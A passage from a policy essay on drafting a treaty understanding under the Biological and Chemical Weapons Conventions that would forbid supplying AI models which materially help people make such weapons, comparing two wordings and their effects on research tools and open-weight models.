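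Even if the effort succeeded, the red line would be incomplete. Each treaty's parties would have to adopt their own text, and neither text could cover help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Some delegates have wondered privately whether another forum would be better for biological weapons, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. For AI, the protocol would be a worse fit than the existing treaties, because it prohibits only the use of these weapons, and the red line is meant to apply long before anyone uses one.

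### Drafting an understanding

A conference could begin with a short sentence that suits either treaty:

> The duty to prevent these weapons includes forbidding anyone to supply an AI model that materially helps people make them.

The short sentence covers the weapons-help case, since the group gets material help and the company's good intentions make no difference. But it also covers tools that scientists need. A program that plans how to make a new medicine may be equally good at planning how to make a nerve agent. The OPCW experts recommended exploring such programs to find unknown routes to chemical warfare agents, so that inspectors could prepare for them. The short sentence would forbid a software company to supply the OPCW with such a tool.

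A longer version takes account of who receives the model and what the supplier could have known:

> States must prohibit anyone under their jurisdiction or control from supplying an AI model to unvetted users in any country if the supplier knows, or would know from reasonable testing, that the model gives those users materially more help with making these weapons than they could get without AI.

| AI tool | Short sentence | Longer sentence |
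|---|---|---|
| The chatbot in the weapons-help case | Forbidden | Forbidden, if reasonable testing would have revealed the help it gives |
| Program that plans chemical reactions and materially helps with weapons, free to download | Forbidden | Forbidden, on the same condition |
| The same program, supplied only to laboratories the vendor has vetted | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Program that identifies a substance from measurements of a sample | Allowed | Allowed |

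The words "without AI" stop companies from measuring each model only against its competitors, and the words "in any country" cover weapons made abroad, which Article IV does not.

The longer sentence still has a drawback. Scientists can now install some reaction-planning programs on their own computers without asking anyone. If tests showed that such a program gave material help with chemical weapons, its developer would have to withdraw the public version and check each user, but copies already downloaded would remain in circulation. The same would apply to a general model with openly published weights if users could easily remove its safeguards. Any red line involves such losses by definition, but governments that see open models as their best access to the technology may not accept them.

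The word "materially" would also cause disputes. Regulators could define it with a numerical threshold, such as doubling a novice's chance of completing a key laboratory task. The 2025 trial with novices was too imprecise to show whether a company had exceeded such a threshold. Governments would have to decide in advance whether an uncertain result permits a release.

The longer sentence fits the BWC better than the CWC. Article IV of the BWC is about prevention, so it can reasonably be read to include a duty to test. Article VI of the CWC also requires preventive measures, but only for toxic chemicals in places under a state's jurisdiction or control. If the group were abroad, the parties would have to rely on the CWC's ban on assistance, which presumably requires the helper to know something about the weapon. A company that failed to test its model may have known nothing. The CWC's parties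 could adopt the sentence by a two-thirds vote, but a government that voted against it would have good grounds to call it a new obligation. Under the BWC, however, a single objection could block adoption.
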